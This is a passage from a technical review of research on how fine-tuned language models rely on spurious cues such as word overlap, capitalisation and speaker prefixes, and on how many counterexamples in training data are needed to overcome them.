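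The Llama models also differ from BERT in training method and prompt, as well as size. They were trained with QLoRA, which compresses and freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, whereas BERT's own weights were trained directly. The Llama prompts also stated the task, asking for a rating according to the review. In the feature-strength experiments, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it, so the instruction alone could have reduced the gap. Such instructions don't always prevent reliance on a cue, since the math-grading models were instructed to judge the reasoning and the final answer and still followed the opinion at 95%.

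A very small model can also be robust if its structure suits the cue. A2R, with 2 million parameters, first selects the sentences that seem relevant and then classifies the text using only those. Its gap for the country or city sentence was 0.4 points on Yelp and 0.9 in the emotions task, probably because it could discard the whole sentence. Selecting sentences cannot remove an author's style, and for that cue its gaps were 33 and 52 points. Its ordinary performance was also considerably weaker, with only about 50% accuracy on the normal Yelp test.

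The other experiments do little to isolate the effect of size. Matton and colleagues publish averages over their six models from one training seed. These averages show that the fall persists in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but not whether it comes later in the larger ones. In the feature-strength experiments, the order of features was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model and the 1.7-billion one (rank correlation 0.82). Larger models thus seem to prefer broadly the same cues, but the experiments don't show how much evidence they need to abandon them.

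Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, included a model with 70 billion parameters, but mostly studied generated answers. They compared training sets with 10% and 90% spurious examples, using supervised fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, especially when every preferred answer in the spurious data was "no answer", but on arithmetic problems it was about the same or slightly higher. A model that learns to add an irrelevant word to its answers can still answer correctly, whereas a classifier that follows a misleading cue gives the wrong label. Shuieh and colleagues found some evidence that larger models were more robust, but called it inconclusive. Because they tested only two shares of spurious examples, they could not determine whether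 model size changes the share at which accuracy begins to fall.

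## Experiments that add a few counterexamples

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the last step to full strength removed all the remaining exceptions at once, so the results don't show how few exceptions would have kept the models accurate. Studies from 2020 to 2022 mostly started instead with training data in which a cue always pointed to the right label, then added counterexamples until the model used the content. The number needed ranged from none to hundreds, depending largely on how easily the model could learn the content.

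### Why counterexamples have more effect than clean examples

A clean example, which lacks the cue, doesn't show a model what to do when the cue and the content disagree. Suppose 1,980 of 2,000 reviews carry a speaker prefix that always matches the label, and the other 20 are clean. The rule "follow the prefix if there is one, otherwise use the content" fits all 2,000, yet it misclassifies every new review with a wrong prefix. If the 20 reviews are instead counterexamples, with prefixes that point to the wrong label, the rule gets all 20 wrong and the model must learn a different rule to fit them.

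Gradient size also matters because, as in gradient starvation, a review's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. Once the model has learned the prefix but none of the content, the gradients of the 20 clean reviews total 10. Nothing stops the model from becoming more confident in the prefix, so the total for the prefixed reviews keeps falling, from about 20 at a margin of 4.6 to 1.8 at a margin of 7.

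Counterexamples limit that confidence. With 20 of them, the push towards the prefix and the push against it balance at a margin of 4.6, the log-odds of a cue that is right 99% of the time. At that margin, the counterexamples and the aligned reviews each exert a total push of about 20, and neither total shrinks until the model learns some of the content. As it does, it needs the prefix less to classify the aligned reviews, while the counterexamples still push against the prefix, so the model relies on it less.

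This calculation gives the cue and the content separate weights. A real network mixes them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how many counterexamples a model will need.

### Ten to a hundred exceptions in 10,000 sentences

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether more pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs. They generated sentences for 20 two-label tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" (the linguistic feature) and contains the word "the" (the surface feature), and no negative sentence has either. A classifier could therefore use either feature to label every training sentence correctly. The other surface features are sentence length, whether the sentence starts with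 "the", whether "the" comes before "a", and whether the sentence is in title case.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples labelled according to the linguistic feature. These covered both kinds of conflict, "-ing" without "the" and "the" without "-ing". The surface feature therefore agreed with the label in 99.9, 99.7 or 99% of sentences, compared with 100% without counterexamples.

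Warstadt and colleagues tested the models on conflicting sentences built from different templates and calculated the Matthews correlation between predictions and labels. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 means it always follows the surface feature, and 0 means it favours neither. The 13 models were versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They pretrained 12 of the models, three for each of four amounts of text, and the 13th was the public version.

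| Words of pretraining text | Where preference switches to the linguistic feature | Counterexamples in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | switch not complete at 1% | more than 100 |
| 10 million | between 0.3 and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | between 0.3 and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | between 0.1 and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion (public version) | already partly switched at 0% | 0 for some tasks |

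The switch is very sudden on a percentage scale. All the changes happen between agreement rates of 99% and 100%, so a sweep that ended at 99% would miss them. It is still steep on a logarithmic scale, because preference changes within roughly one tripling of the counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues call it a phase transition, but four settings are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The results also combine 20 tasks, and the switch doesn't happen at the same point in all of them. Most models used the linguistic feature even without counterexamples when the cue was sentence length, while title case was the surface feature they preferred most strongly.

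Title case is the closest of the five cues to Singh's capitals cue. When it competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to use the verbs reliably. The public RoBERTa needed only 10. With 16 sentences per update, those 10 appeared in at most 10 of the 625 updates in each pass through the data. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never learned to follow the verbs, so a model can abandon a shortcut without learning the content.

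Most of the models could already recognize the linguistic features. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on tasks with only one relevant feature, nearly all scored close to the maximum, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. Pretraining therefore changed which features the models preferred more than which ones they could detect. However, the models also differed in size and in the sources of their pretraining text. Those pretrained on 1 million words had about 45 million parameters, compared with 125 million for the others, and the public RoBERTa had also trained on news, web pages and stories.

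The models with at least 10 million words of pretraining generally switched from the surface feature to the linguistic one with 100 counterexamples or fewer, while the math-grading models described earlier still followed the appended opinion with about 175. The linguistic features always determine the label, so an ideal learner that could recognize them would ignore the surface feature as soon as the agreement rate dropped below 100%. The math-grading models had only a weak content signal as an alternative to the opinion.

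Both rules fit validation data drawn from the ambiguous training distribution, so it takes a few conflicting examples to reveal the switch. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, added different amounts of counterexamples to three of these tasks to produce RoBERTa models that differed in accuracy on conflicting examples. Accuracy on ten conflicting sentences ranked a pair of models correctly 90 to 95% of the time.

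### How easily a model can extract each feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether one could predict how many counterexamples a model needs. They hypothesized that it needs fewer if it can extract the content feature easily relative to the cue.

The study measured how easily a classifier can extract a feature using minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset's labels to someone who already has the texts. A classifier trains on a very small block of labelled examples and predicts the labels in the next block, then trains on both blocks and predicts a third, and so on through the dataset. Each label takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to that label, so a correct label takes 1 bit if the classifier gave it 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 0.014 bits at 99%. A feature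 that the classifier learns from a few examples therefore has a short description length. The relative extractability of the content is the cue's description length divided by the content's, and it is above 1 if the content is easier to extract than the cue.

In the starting data, half the examples had both the cue and the content feature and were positive. The other half had neither and were negative. Lovering and colleagues then introduced negative examples that had the cue alone, at rates from 0.1 to 50%. These rates are not agreement rates. If the new examples replace equal numbers of the two original kinds, they correspond to the following:

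| Rate of cue-only examples | Number in 2,000 | Number in 200,000 | Share of examples with the cue that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 200 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 2,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 100 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 200 | 20,000 | 82% |
| 20% | 400 | 40,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 33% |

One experiment trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2. When the content feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the cue, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to eliminate the errors. When the content feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

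The description lengths explain much of this contrast. Transmitting 200,000 labels takes 200,000 bits if each label is given a 50% probability. The labels for the presence of the number 1 took about 290 bits, but those for the matching feature took nearly 400,000, because the classifier overfitted the early blocks and made confident mistakes on the next ones. The network's failure therefore reflects how hard the matching feature was to learn, as well as any preference for the cue.

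Lovering and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, starting from 2,000 examples. Each of the 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a cue such as sentence length, tense or particular words. The researchers recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model reached an F-score above 0.99. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 all reached this score on every dataset at one of the tested rates. The models tended to use the rule even without counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the cue, but they needed a substantially higher rate when it was much harder to extract.

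The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The relationship is strong but far from exact. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other models, possibly because Lovering and colleagues gave it a classification layer instead of having it generate text, as it did in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the hypothesis to training with rewards.

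The rate of counterexamples at which a model's score reaches 0.99 shows little about how suddenly the score rose, because a slow rise from 0.7 and a jump at the last step can give the same rate. For the easiest number task, the errors disappeared within the first 0.1 percentage points, which is abrupt on a percentage scale. But the smallest number of counterexamples tested was 200, so the shape of the curve between 1 and 200 on a logarithmic scale is unknown. For harder features, the required rates extend across much of the percentage scale, and plotting them on a logarithmic axis, as Lovering and colleagues do, makes them easier to compare.

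The counterexamples also covered only one kind of conflict, the cue without the content feature. No training example had the content feature without the cue, so a rule requiring both would fit all the data. The grammar test sets had no such examples either, so a high score on them shows that a model no longer treats the cue as sufficient for a positive label, but not whether it still treats the cue as necessary. The number experiment did test this, and the networks with the three harder content features failed to recognize the content without the cue.

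### An opposite result in question answering

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, concluded that shortcuts that are easier to learn take a smaller proportion of counterexamples to overcome, although they might be expected to take more. Their task was reading comprehension, in which a model finds or chooses the answer to a question about a passage.

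They kept the training set at 5,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, or 4,000 from RACE, where the model chooses among four options. For each shortcut, they varied the share of questions it could not solve from 0 to 100% and fine-tuned BERT on each mixture. They then looked for the share at which BERT did equally well on questions the shortcut could solve and on those it could not. The table also gives BERT's description length for questions that only that shortcut could solve. These lengths are comparable only within a dataset.

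| Shortcut | Dataset | Description length, kilobits | Counterexamples at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the first sentence | SQuAD | 4.65 | 70% (3,500) |
| Answer is in the sentence most similar to the question | SQuAD | 4.94 | scores unequal at almost all proportions |
| Answer is the only phrase of the right type | SQuAD | 5.75 | scores unequal at almost all proportions |
| One word in the options goes with the label | RACE | 0.52 | 80% (3,200) |
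| Correct option shares most words with the text | RACE | 4.16 | 90% (3,600) |

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that a model at the point of equal scores no longer uses the shortcut. This may be wrong, for example with the word-overlap shortcut. Among four options, the one with the most overlap would be correct 25% of the time by chance, so the neutral point is 75% counterexamples. At 90% counterexamples, high overlap is evidence against an option. A model with equal scores at 90% could therefore have learned to avoid overlap, offsetting a natural advantage on questions where the right answer repeats the text.

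The two findings can therefore both hold. Lovering and colleagues measured how much evidence a model needs to eliminate nearly all its errors. Whether the two groups of questions get equal scores also depends on how hard each group is without the shortcut. A model could also learn the reversed association faster for an easy cue than for a difficult one, which would make the scores converge sooner.

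This method is useful for comparing shortcuts, but it cannot locate a switch near 100% prevalence. On a percentage scale, the scores converge only once counterexamples are a large majority. If the proportions rose in steps of ten points, as the reported values suggest, the smallest number of counterexamples was 400 or 500, so most of the logarithmic scale was untested. Each dataset also had a fixed size, so the number and fraction of counterexamples changed together.

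An earlier study, *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), likewise found that models did worse on questions that require understanding paraphrase as the share of shortcut questions in training rose. A simple model trained only on the harder questions scored 69% on them. In one example, the model stopped recognizing the paraphrase when more than 70% of the training questions had a shortcut. This is a much lower share than in the tasks with simple grammatical features, which again suggests that the difficulty of the content matters.

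### Exceptions already in the training data

Ordinary datasets usually contain some counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked whether these counterexamples explain why pretrained models resist shortcuts better than models trained from scratch. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of inference pairs with high word overlap, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. BERT scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%, while BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%.

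Of the 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, 727 closely resemble the difficult pairs in HANS, in that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail it. Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those that overlapped most. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most pretrained models were close to chance after 6.4% were removed. Removing the same number of random examples left accuracy unchanged, so the smaller training set cannot explain the fall.

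Because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, this experiment does not show that the 727 pairs alone were responsible. Most of the 25,000 had only partial overlap and contradicted the shortcut less directly. The steady decline suggests a gradual change, but it is plotted against the percentage of training data removed. That percentage cannot be converted to the number of counterexamples left, because no definite boundary separates counterexamples from other pairs. The change could therefore still be sudden when plotted against that number on a logarithmic scale.

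A smaller removal gives clearer evidence that a few hundred examples can matter. Quora Question Pairs is a dataset of about 364,000 pairs, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" exchanged. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the question pairs together with several inference datasets:

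| Removed from the training data | Accuracy on ordinary question pairs | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| 228 random question pairs | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| 228 question pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut | 91.3% | 38.2% |
| 727 inference pairs that contradict it | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| All of HANS, 30,000 inference pairs | 91.5% | 45.3% |

The 228 counterexamples made up 0.06% of the question pairs, but removing them lowered accuracy on PAWS by 6 points more than removing the same number of random pairs. Removing all of HANS had little effect, although many of its pairs also contradict an overlap shortcut. Counterexamples seem to help most when they come from the task itself, and in this experiment that may be because each dataset had its own output layer.

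Counterexamples also need to cover the right kinds of content. About 85% of the 727 MNLI pairs rearrange words, as in "the doctor advised the lawyer" and "the lawyer advised the doctor". BERT scored 75.8% on this type in HANS, but only 59.1% and 52.7% on two types with far fewer counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on the pattern it has to learn.

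Training time also matters. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on high-overlap non-entailment pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Stopping when ordinary validation accuracy levels off may therefore end training before the model has learned much from the exceptions.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) found that larger pretrained models still have this weakness under ordinary training. T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 78.9% on HANS and 51.2% on PAWS. Their method mixes the vectors of examples that a small model gets wrong into those of other examples with the same label. It raised the scores to 84.5% and 65.1% without adding any training examples. Some of the selected examples may be hard without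 being counterexamples, so counterexamples may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that models can learn more from existing counterexamples than they do in ordinary training.

### Number or fraction?

None of these experiments varies the number of counterexamples while holding their fraction fixed. Warstadt and colleagues always used 10,000 sentences, and Shinoda and colleagues fixed the size of each dataset. Lovering and colleagues used 2,000 examples in some experiments and 200,000 in others, but the networks and tasks also differed. Removing examples, as Tu and colleagues did, changes both the number and the fraction.

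The more direct evidence described earlier is mixed. In the feature-strength experiments, only the number of counterexamples mattered, but in Singh's runs with the capitals cue and in the image experiments, a larger share of aligned examples did more damage.

The disagreement may come from how reliably the content predicts the label. In the generated grammar tasks, the content determines every label, so the correct rule is the same with 100 counterexamples in 2,000 examples or in 10,000. The model needs enough counterexamples to discover that rule, so their number should matter most. In film reviews, the content leaves some doubt about the label, so the cue remains useful evidence. Its log-odds are 2.9 with 100 counterexamples in 2,000 examples and 4.6 with 100 in 10,000, so even an ideal learner follows the cue more often in the larger set. In such tasks, the fraction of counterexamples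 matters however many there are.

If training is limited, the fraction of counterexamples could matter even when the content of a sentence always predicts its label, because more aligned examples mean more updates that reinforce the cue between counterexamples. A direct test would compare training sets with 30 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences, 30 in 100,000, and 300 in 100,000. The first two have the same number of counterexamples, and the first and third have the same fraction. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of updates would separate the effect of the data from that of longer training.

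## Cues that occur naturally in datasets

MNLI naturally contains both the word-overlap cue and the counterexamples to it that Tu and colleagues removed. Experimenters can still control how often a natural cue agrees with the label by choosing which examples to train on. Singh did this with word overlap and found that, with training sets of equal size, it produced a gap at most about half as large as capitals did. Most studies of natural cues use the dataset unchanged, so they can show that classifiers outside the laboratory rely on a cue, but not how this reliance grows with the cue's prevalence.

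### Resampling MNLI by word overlap

Singh measured overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Singh then split the pairs at the median overlap and treated high-overlap entailments and low-overlap non-entailments as aligned. At an agreement rate of 99%, a training set of 10,000 pairs had 100 counterexamples. In the balanced test, overlap was unrelated to the label.

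Llama's gap, its accuracy on the aligned test minus its accuracy on the balanced one, rose from −17.1 points at an agreement rate of 0% to 14.7 points at 99%. At 99%, Llama scored 95.75% on the aligned test and 81.05% on the balanced one, while Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%, a gap of 11.4 points. Singh plots results for the rates in between but gives no values, so the slope near 99% is unknown. According to the paper, aligned accuracy rose while balanced accuracy fell only modestly, so most of the change in the gap came from better results on aligned pairs.

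The comparison of remedies included another run at 99% for each model, with the same number of training pairs and the same seed. In these runs, Llama's balanced accuracy was 80.2%, with a gap of 15.0 points, and Gemma's was 81.3%, with a gap of 13.0 points. We should therefore expect differences of a point or two between such runs.

#### The negative gap at 0%

At 0% agreement, the training data contain the same cue in reverse, which could explain the negative gap. A model that learned this reversed rule would do badly on the aligned test, where the rule always fails, and better on the balanced test, where it holds for half the pairs. Singh instead attributes the gap to the balanced test being easier than the aligned one.

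The result at 50% would distinguish the two explanations, because overlap then doesn't help predict the label in training. The gap should still be well below zero if the balanced test is easier, but close to zero if the reversed cue is responsible.

The gaps at the two ends of the curve, −17.1 and 14.7, already favour the reversed cue over test difficulty as an explanation. If test difficulty shifts the gap by the same amount at every agreement rate, and the reversed cue has as much effect as the original, then test difficulty accounts for about 1 point and the cue for about 16. There is also little reason to expect the balanced test to be easier, because it contains high-overlap non-entailments, which classifiers usually find hard.

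The paper does not state the label balance, which could also matter. If Singh kept MNLI's ratio of about two non-entailments to one entailment, always predicting non-entailment would score about 67% on the merged labels, and the models' 81 to 82% would be a much weaker result than it looks.

Such an imbalance could explain only a small part of the negative gap. With a median split, between 33 and 40% of the aligned pairs in MNLI must be entailments, so a classifier that always answered "non-entailment" would score at most 7 points lower on an aligned test drawn from them than on the balanced test. The effect could be larger if the aligned test had a different composition. One passage in the paper calls that test the "high-overlap ID set", and if high-overlap entailments made up most of it, any tendency to answer "non-entailment" would lower the score substantially.

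### Why overlap does less damage than capitals

Singh's main plots show a gap of about 51 points for Llama with capitals and 15 with overlap. This exaggerates the difference, because the capitals sweep almost certainly used 2,000 training examples and the overlap sweep used 10,000. The comparison of remedies used 10,000 for all three cues, at a nominal share of 99%:

| Cue | Llama, aligned | Llama, cue-free or balanced | Llama, gap | Gemma, aligned | Gemma, cue-free or balanced | Gemma, gap |
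|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 99.8% | 69.6% | 30.2 | 98.6% | 61.2% | 37.4 |
| Speaker prefix | 100% | 86.0% | 14.0 | 99.7% | 88.2% | 11.5 |
| Word overlap | 95.2% | 80.2% | 15.0 | 94.3% | 81.3% | 13.0 |

Each aligned accuracy in the table is the sum of the other two figures. The gap with overlap is about half the gap with capitals for Llama and a third of it for Gemma. It is close to the gap with the speaker prefix.

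The statistics of the training data cannot explain why overlap lowered accuracy less than capitals did. With either cue, an ideal learner with 93% content accuracy would score about 73% on the cue-free or balanced test. Both models scored below this with capitals but 7 to 9 points above it with overlap.

In the sweep, Llama had a balanced score of 81.05% and an aligned score of 95.75%, so it classified about 66% of conflicting pairs correctly. Gemma classified 71% of them correctly, and the ideal learner would classify 47%. Both models therefore relied on overlap less than its agreement rate would justify. The comparison is approximate because overlap is also part of the content.

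A likely reason is that the models could not measure the cue exactly. The rule "high overlap means entailment" would score 100% on the aligned test, yet the models got 4 to 6% of those pairs wrong. Letter case is obvious from almost any word, but applying the median split requires matching the words of two sentences, estimating the shared fraction and comparing it with a threshold. Two pairs with overlaps just above and just below the median look almost the same but have opposite cue values. The models therefore treat overlap as a graded feature, which predicts the label less reliably than the nominal 99% suggests.

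The counterexamples to the overlap cue were also more informative than those to the capitals cue. The 100 overlap counterexamples covered both non-entailments with high overlap and entailments with low overlap, while the roughly 50 capitals counterexamples were all negative reviews in lower case.

Overlap also carries some real information about entailment, since a hypothesis that repeats part of the premise is often true if the premise is. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of how well overlap alone predicts the label. A rule that assigned the highest overlaps to entailment, the middle ones to contradiction and the lowest to neutral reached a weighted F1 of 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on a subset filtered to be hard.

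Some reliance on word overlap is therefore useful on ordinary data, and a balanced test overstates the harm because it removes the natural correlation between overlap and the label. But that correlation cannot explain the models' good results on Singh's balanced test, where overlap did not help. The real information in overlap could have contributed to those results only indirectly. Matching the words of two sentences is part of comparing their meanings, so learning the shortcut may interfere less with learning the task.

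### The overlap heuristic and HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the test set that Tu and colleagues later used. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built it to test whether models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They defined three increasingly narrow heuristics. A model might predict entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, whenever they appear there as an unbroken sequence, or whenever that sequence is a complete grammatical unit. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

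Four models with high scores on MNLI got nearly every entailment in HANS right, but in most cases they got fewer than 10% of the non-entailments right. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored higher on some other constructions, including 39% on one type that joins two nouns with "and".

McCoy and colleagues also counted how often the heuristics work in MNLI:

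| Relation of hypothesis to premise | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share that support the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its words appear in the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| It is an unbroken sequence in the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

In Dranker and colleagues' terms, the first row describes a strong cue with very low prevalence, since its 2,419 pairs are only about 0.6% of the training set. BERT still applied the heuristic to almost every pair in HANS. It may have generalized from the many pairs with high but incomplete overlap, so the share of examples with complete overlap is a poor measure of how much the training data supported the heuristic.

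The 261 contradicting pairs may also be weaker evidence against the overlap heuristic than they appear. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these by learning that such a negation means contradiction, while still applying the heuristic to other pairs. Without these 133 pairs, only 128 counterexamples remain, and the heuristic holds for 94% of the remaining pairs.

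More recent results show that BERT still has this weakness under standard training. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned it on MNLI ten times, and its accuracy averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. It labeled 94.7% of the HANS pairs "entailment", which implies that it correctly labeled only about 7% of the non-entailments. GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS without fine-tuning or examples. It was therefore much less likely to treat overlap as entailment, but this result does not show how such a model would behave after fine-tuning on data where overlap and entailment usually occur together.

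### Finding cues that nobody inserted

The agreement rate of a natural cue is an estimate that depends on how one defines the cue. McCoy and colleagues found that 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap are labelled entailment, with 261 exceptions. Tu and colleagues counted 727 exceptions in the same dataset, so even apparently similar definitions can give very different numbers.

A lower threshold gives a much weaker cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) took a sample of MNLI with equal numbers of the three labels and found that 54% of the pairs sharing more than half the words of the shorter sentence were entailments. The odds of entailment were 3.18 times as high for these pairs as for the others. A two-valued cue that agrees with the label 64% of the time gives the same ratio. Singh's range of 0 to 99% therefore extends far beyond the natural strength of a moderate overlap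 cue.

UNMASK is an automated method for finding naturally occurring spurious cues in a dataset and testing whether a classifier uses them. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the method counts the pattern as a cue the classifier uses.

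From 625 candidates in MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten patterns. The tests confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same outcome for all three seeds. These are six of the ten:

| Pattern | Associated label | Share of that label's pairs with the pattern | Odds ratio | Fall in the label's probability when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 88.5% | 3.5 | 15.0 points |
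| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 38.7% | 3.2 | 13.2 points |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 31.6% | 2.9 | 7.9 points |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 9.1% | 3.3 | 11.1 points |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 6.4% | 5.6 | 8.6 points |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 1.0% | 10.0 | 7.4 points |

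A cue's effect seems to depend more on how common it is than on how strongly it predicts the label. Across all ten patterns, the fall in probability has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the share of pairs containing the pattern and about −0.3 with the odds ratio. These correlations, calculated from the published figures, are only suggestive, because three of the patterns measure overlap in different ways and removing overlap from a pair means changing more words than removing "never". When an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so each measured fall in probability is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue.

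The pattern in the bottom row had the highest odds ratio but failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation, which passed the test. The pattern is rare, so it most likely failed because there were too few examples for the drop to be statistically significant.

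BERT used three contradiction patterns that had almost no effect on RoBERTa, although both models trained on the same data. RoBERTa also scored 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT. The same share of examples with a cue can therefore harm one model much more than another, so the dataset alone does not determine the share at which a cue becomes harmful.

#### When a cue word is part of the content

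Sentiment classification gave the opposite result. The method found words that strongly predicted the labels in SST-2 and in IMDB, another set of film reviews, but BERT did not depend on any of the words that had enough examples to test. Removing these words changed its probabilities by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words like "excellent" and "worst" express the sentiment itself. If GPT-4o replaces such a word with one of similar meaning, a classifier that uses the content should give the same answer.

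Most predictions on SST-2 do depend on shortcuts by a different definition. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. They called a prediction shortcut-cued if the three tokens that contributed most to it were among the 5% of tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label. On SST-2, between 84 and 89% of predictions met this criterion. However, the criterion does not separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Bihani and Rayz give "awesome" as an example of a shortcut and recognize that it is better evidence of sentiment than an exclamation mark, but their percentages include both. The figures therefore measure dependence on words characteristic of a label, which are often legitimate evidence of sentiment in a film review.

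The same problem affects UNMASK's results on toxic comments. All ten patterns in that dataset passed the main test. Removing insults like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points. An insult is usually part of what makes a comment toxic, so some rewritten comments may really have been less toxic. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept their correct label.

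#### Good calibration does not rule out a shortcut

*The Reliability Paradox* mainly examined whether good calibration is a sign of sound decision rules. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the models' calibration error was only 0.01, yet 92 to 97% of their predictions were cued by shortcuts. Matton and colleagues' models also relied on a cue and stayed well calibrated on data that matched the training set.

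The broader claim, that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, has weaker support. The calibration errors on SST-2 were between 0.44 and 0.47, even though the models' F1 scores were at least 0.90. A confident two-label classifier that is at least 90% accurate should have an error of about 0.1 or less. Comparing accuracy with the probability of "positive", even when the model predicted "negative", would produce errors near 0.45. If that happened, the errors on the four two-label tasks are not comparable with those on the other four, and a relationship between calibration and shortcuts across the datasets means little.

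### Alcohol, smoking and drug use in hospital notes

A cue can cause a particular kind of error that overall accuracy hides. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify hospital patients, from their social histories, as current drug users, past users or patients with no recorded use. They compared false positive rates between patients who drank or smoked and those who did not or whose status was unknown. The false positive rate is the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model classified as current or past users.

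| False positive rate | Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Patient drinks or used to drink | 73.1% | 32.4% |
| No recorded alcohol use | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| Patient smokes or used to smoke | 74.1% | 36.4% |
| No recorded smoking | 33.7% | 7.3% |

Fine-tuning made the model much less likely to report drug use for any patient, but it did not clearly reduce the model's dependence on recorded alcohol use and smoking. All four rates fell by more than half, and Sakib and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps to override biases from pretraining. However, those rates combine the effect of the cue with the model's general tendency to report drug use, which log-odds separate. Recorded alcohol use raised the log-odds of a false positive by about 1.5 before fine-tuning and 1.2 afterwards, and smoking raised them by 1.7 before and 2.0 afterwards.

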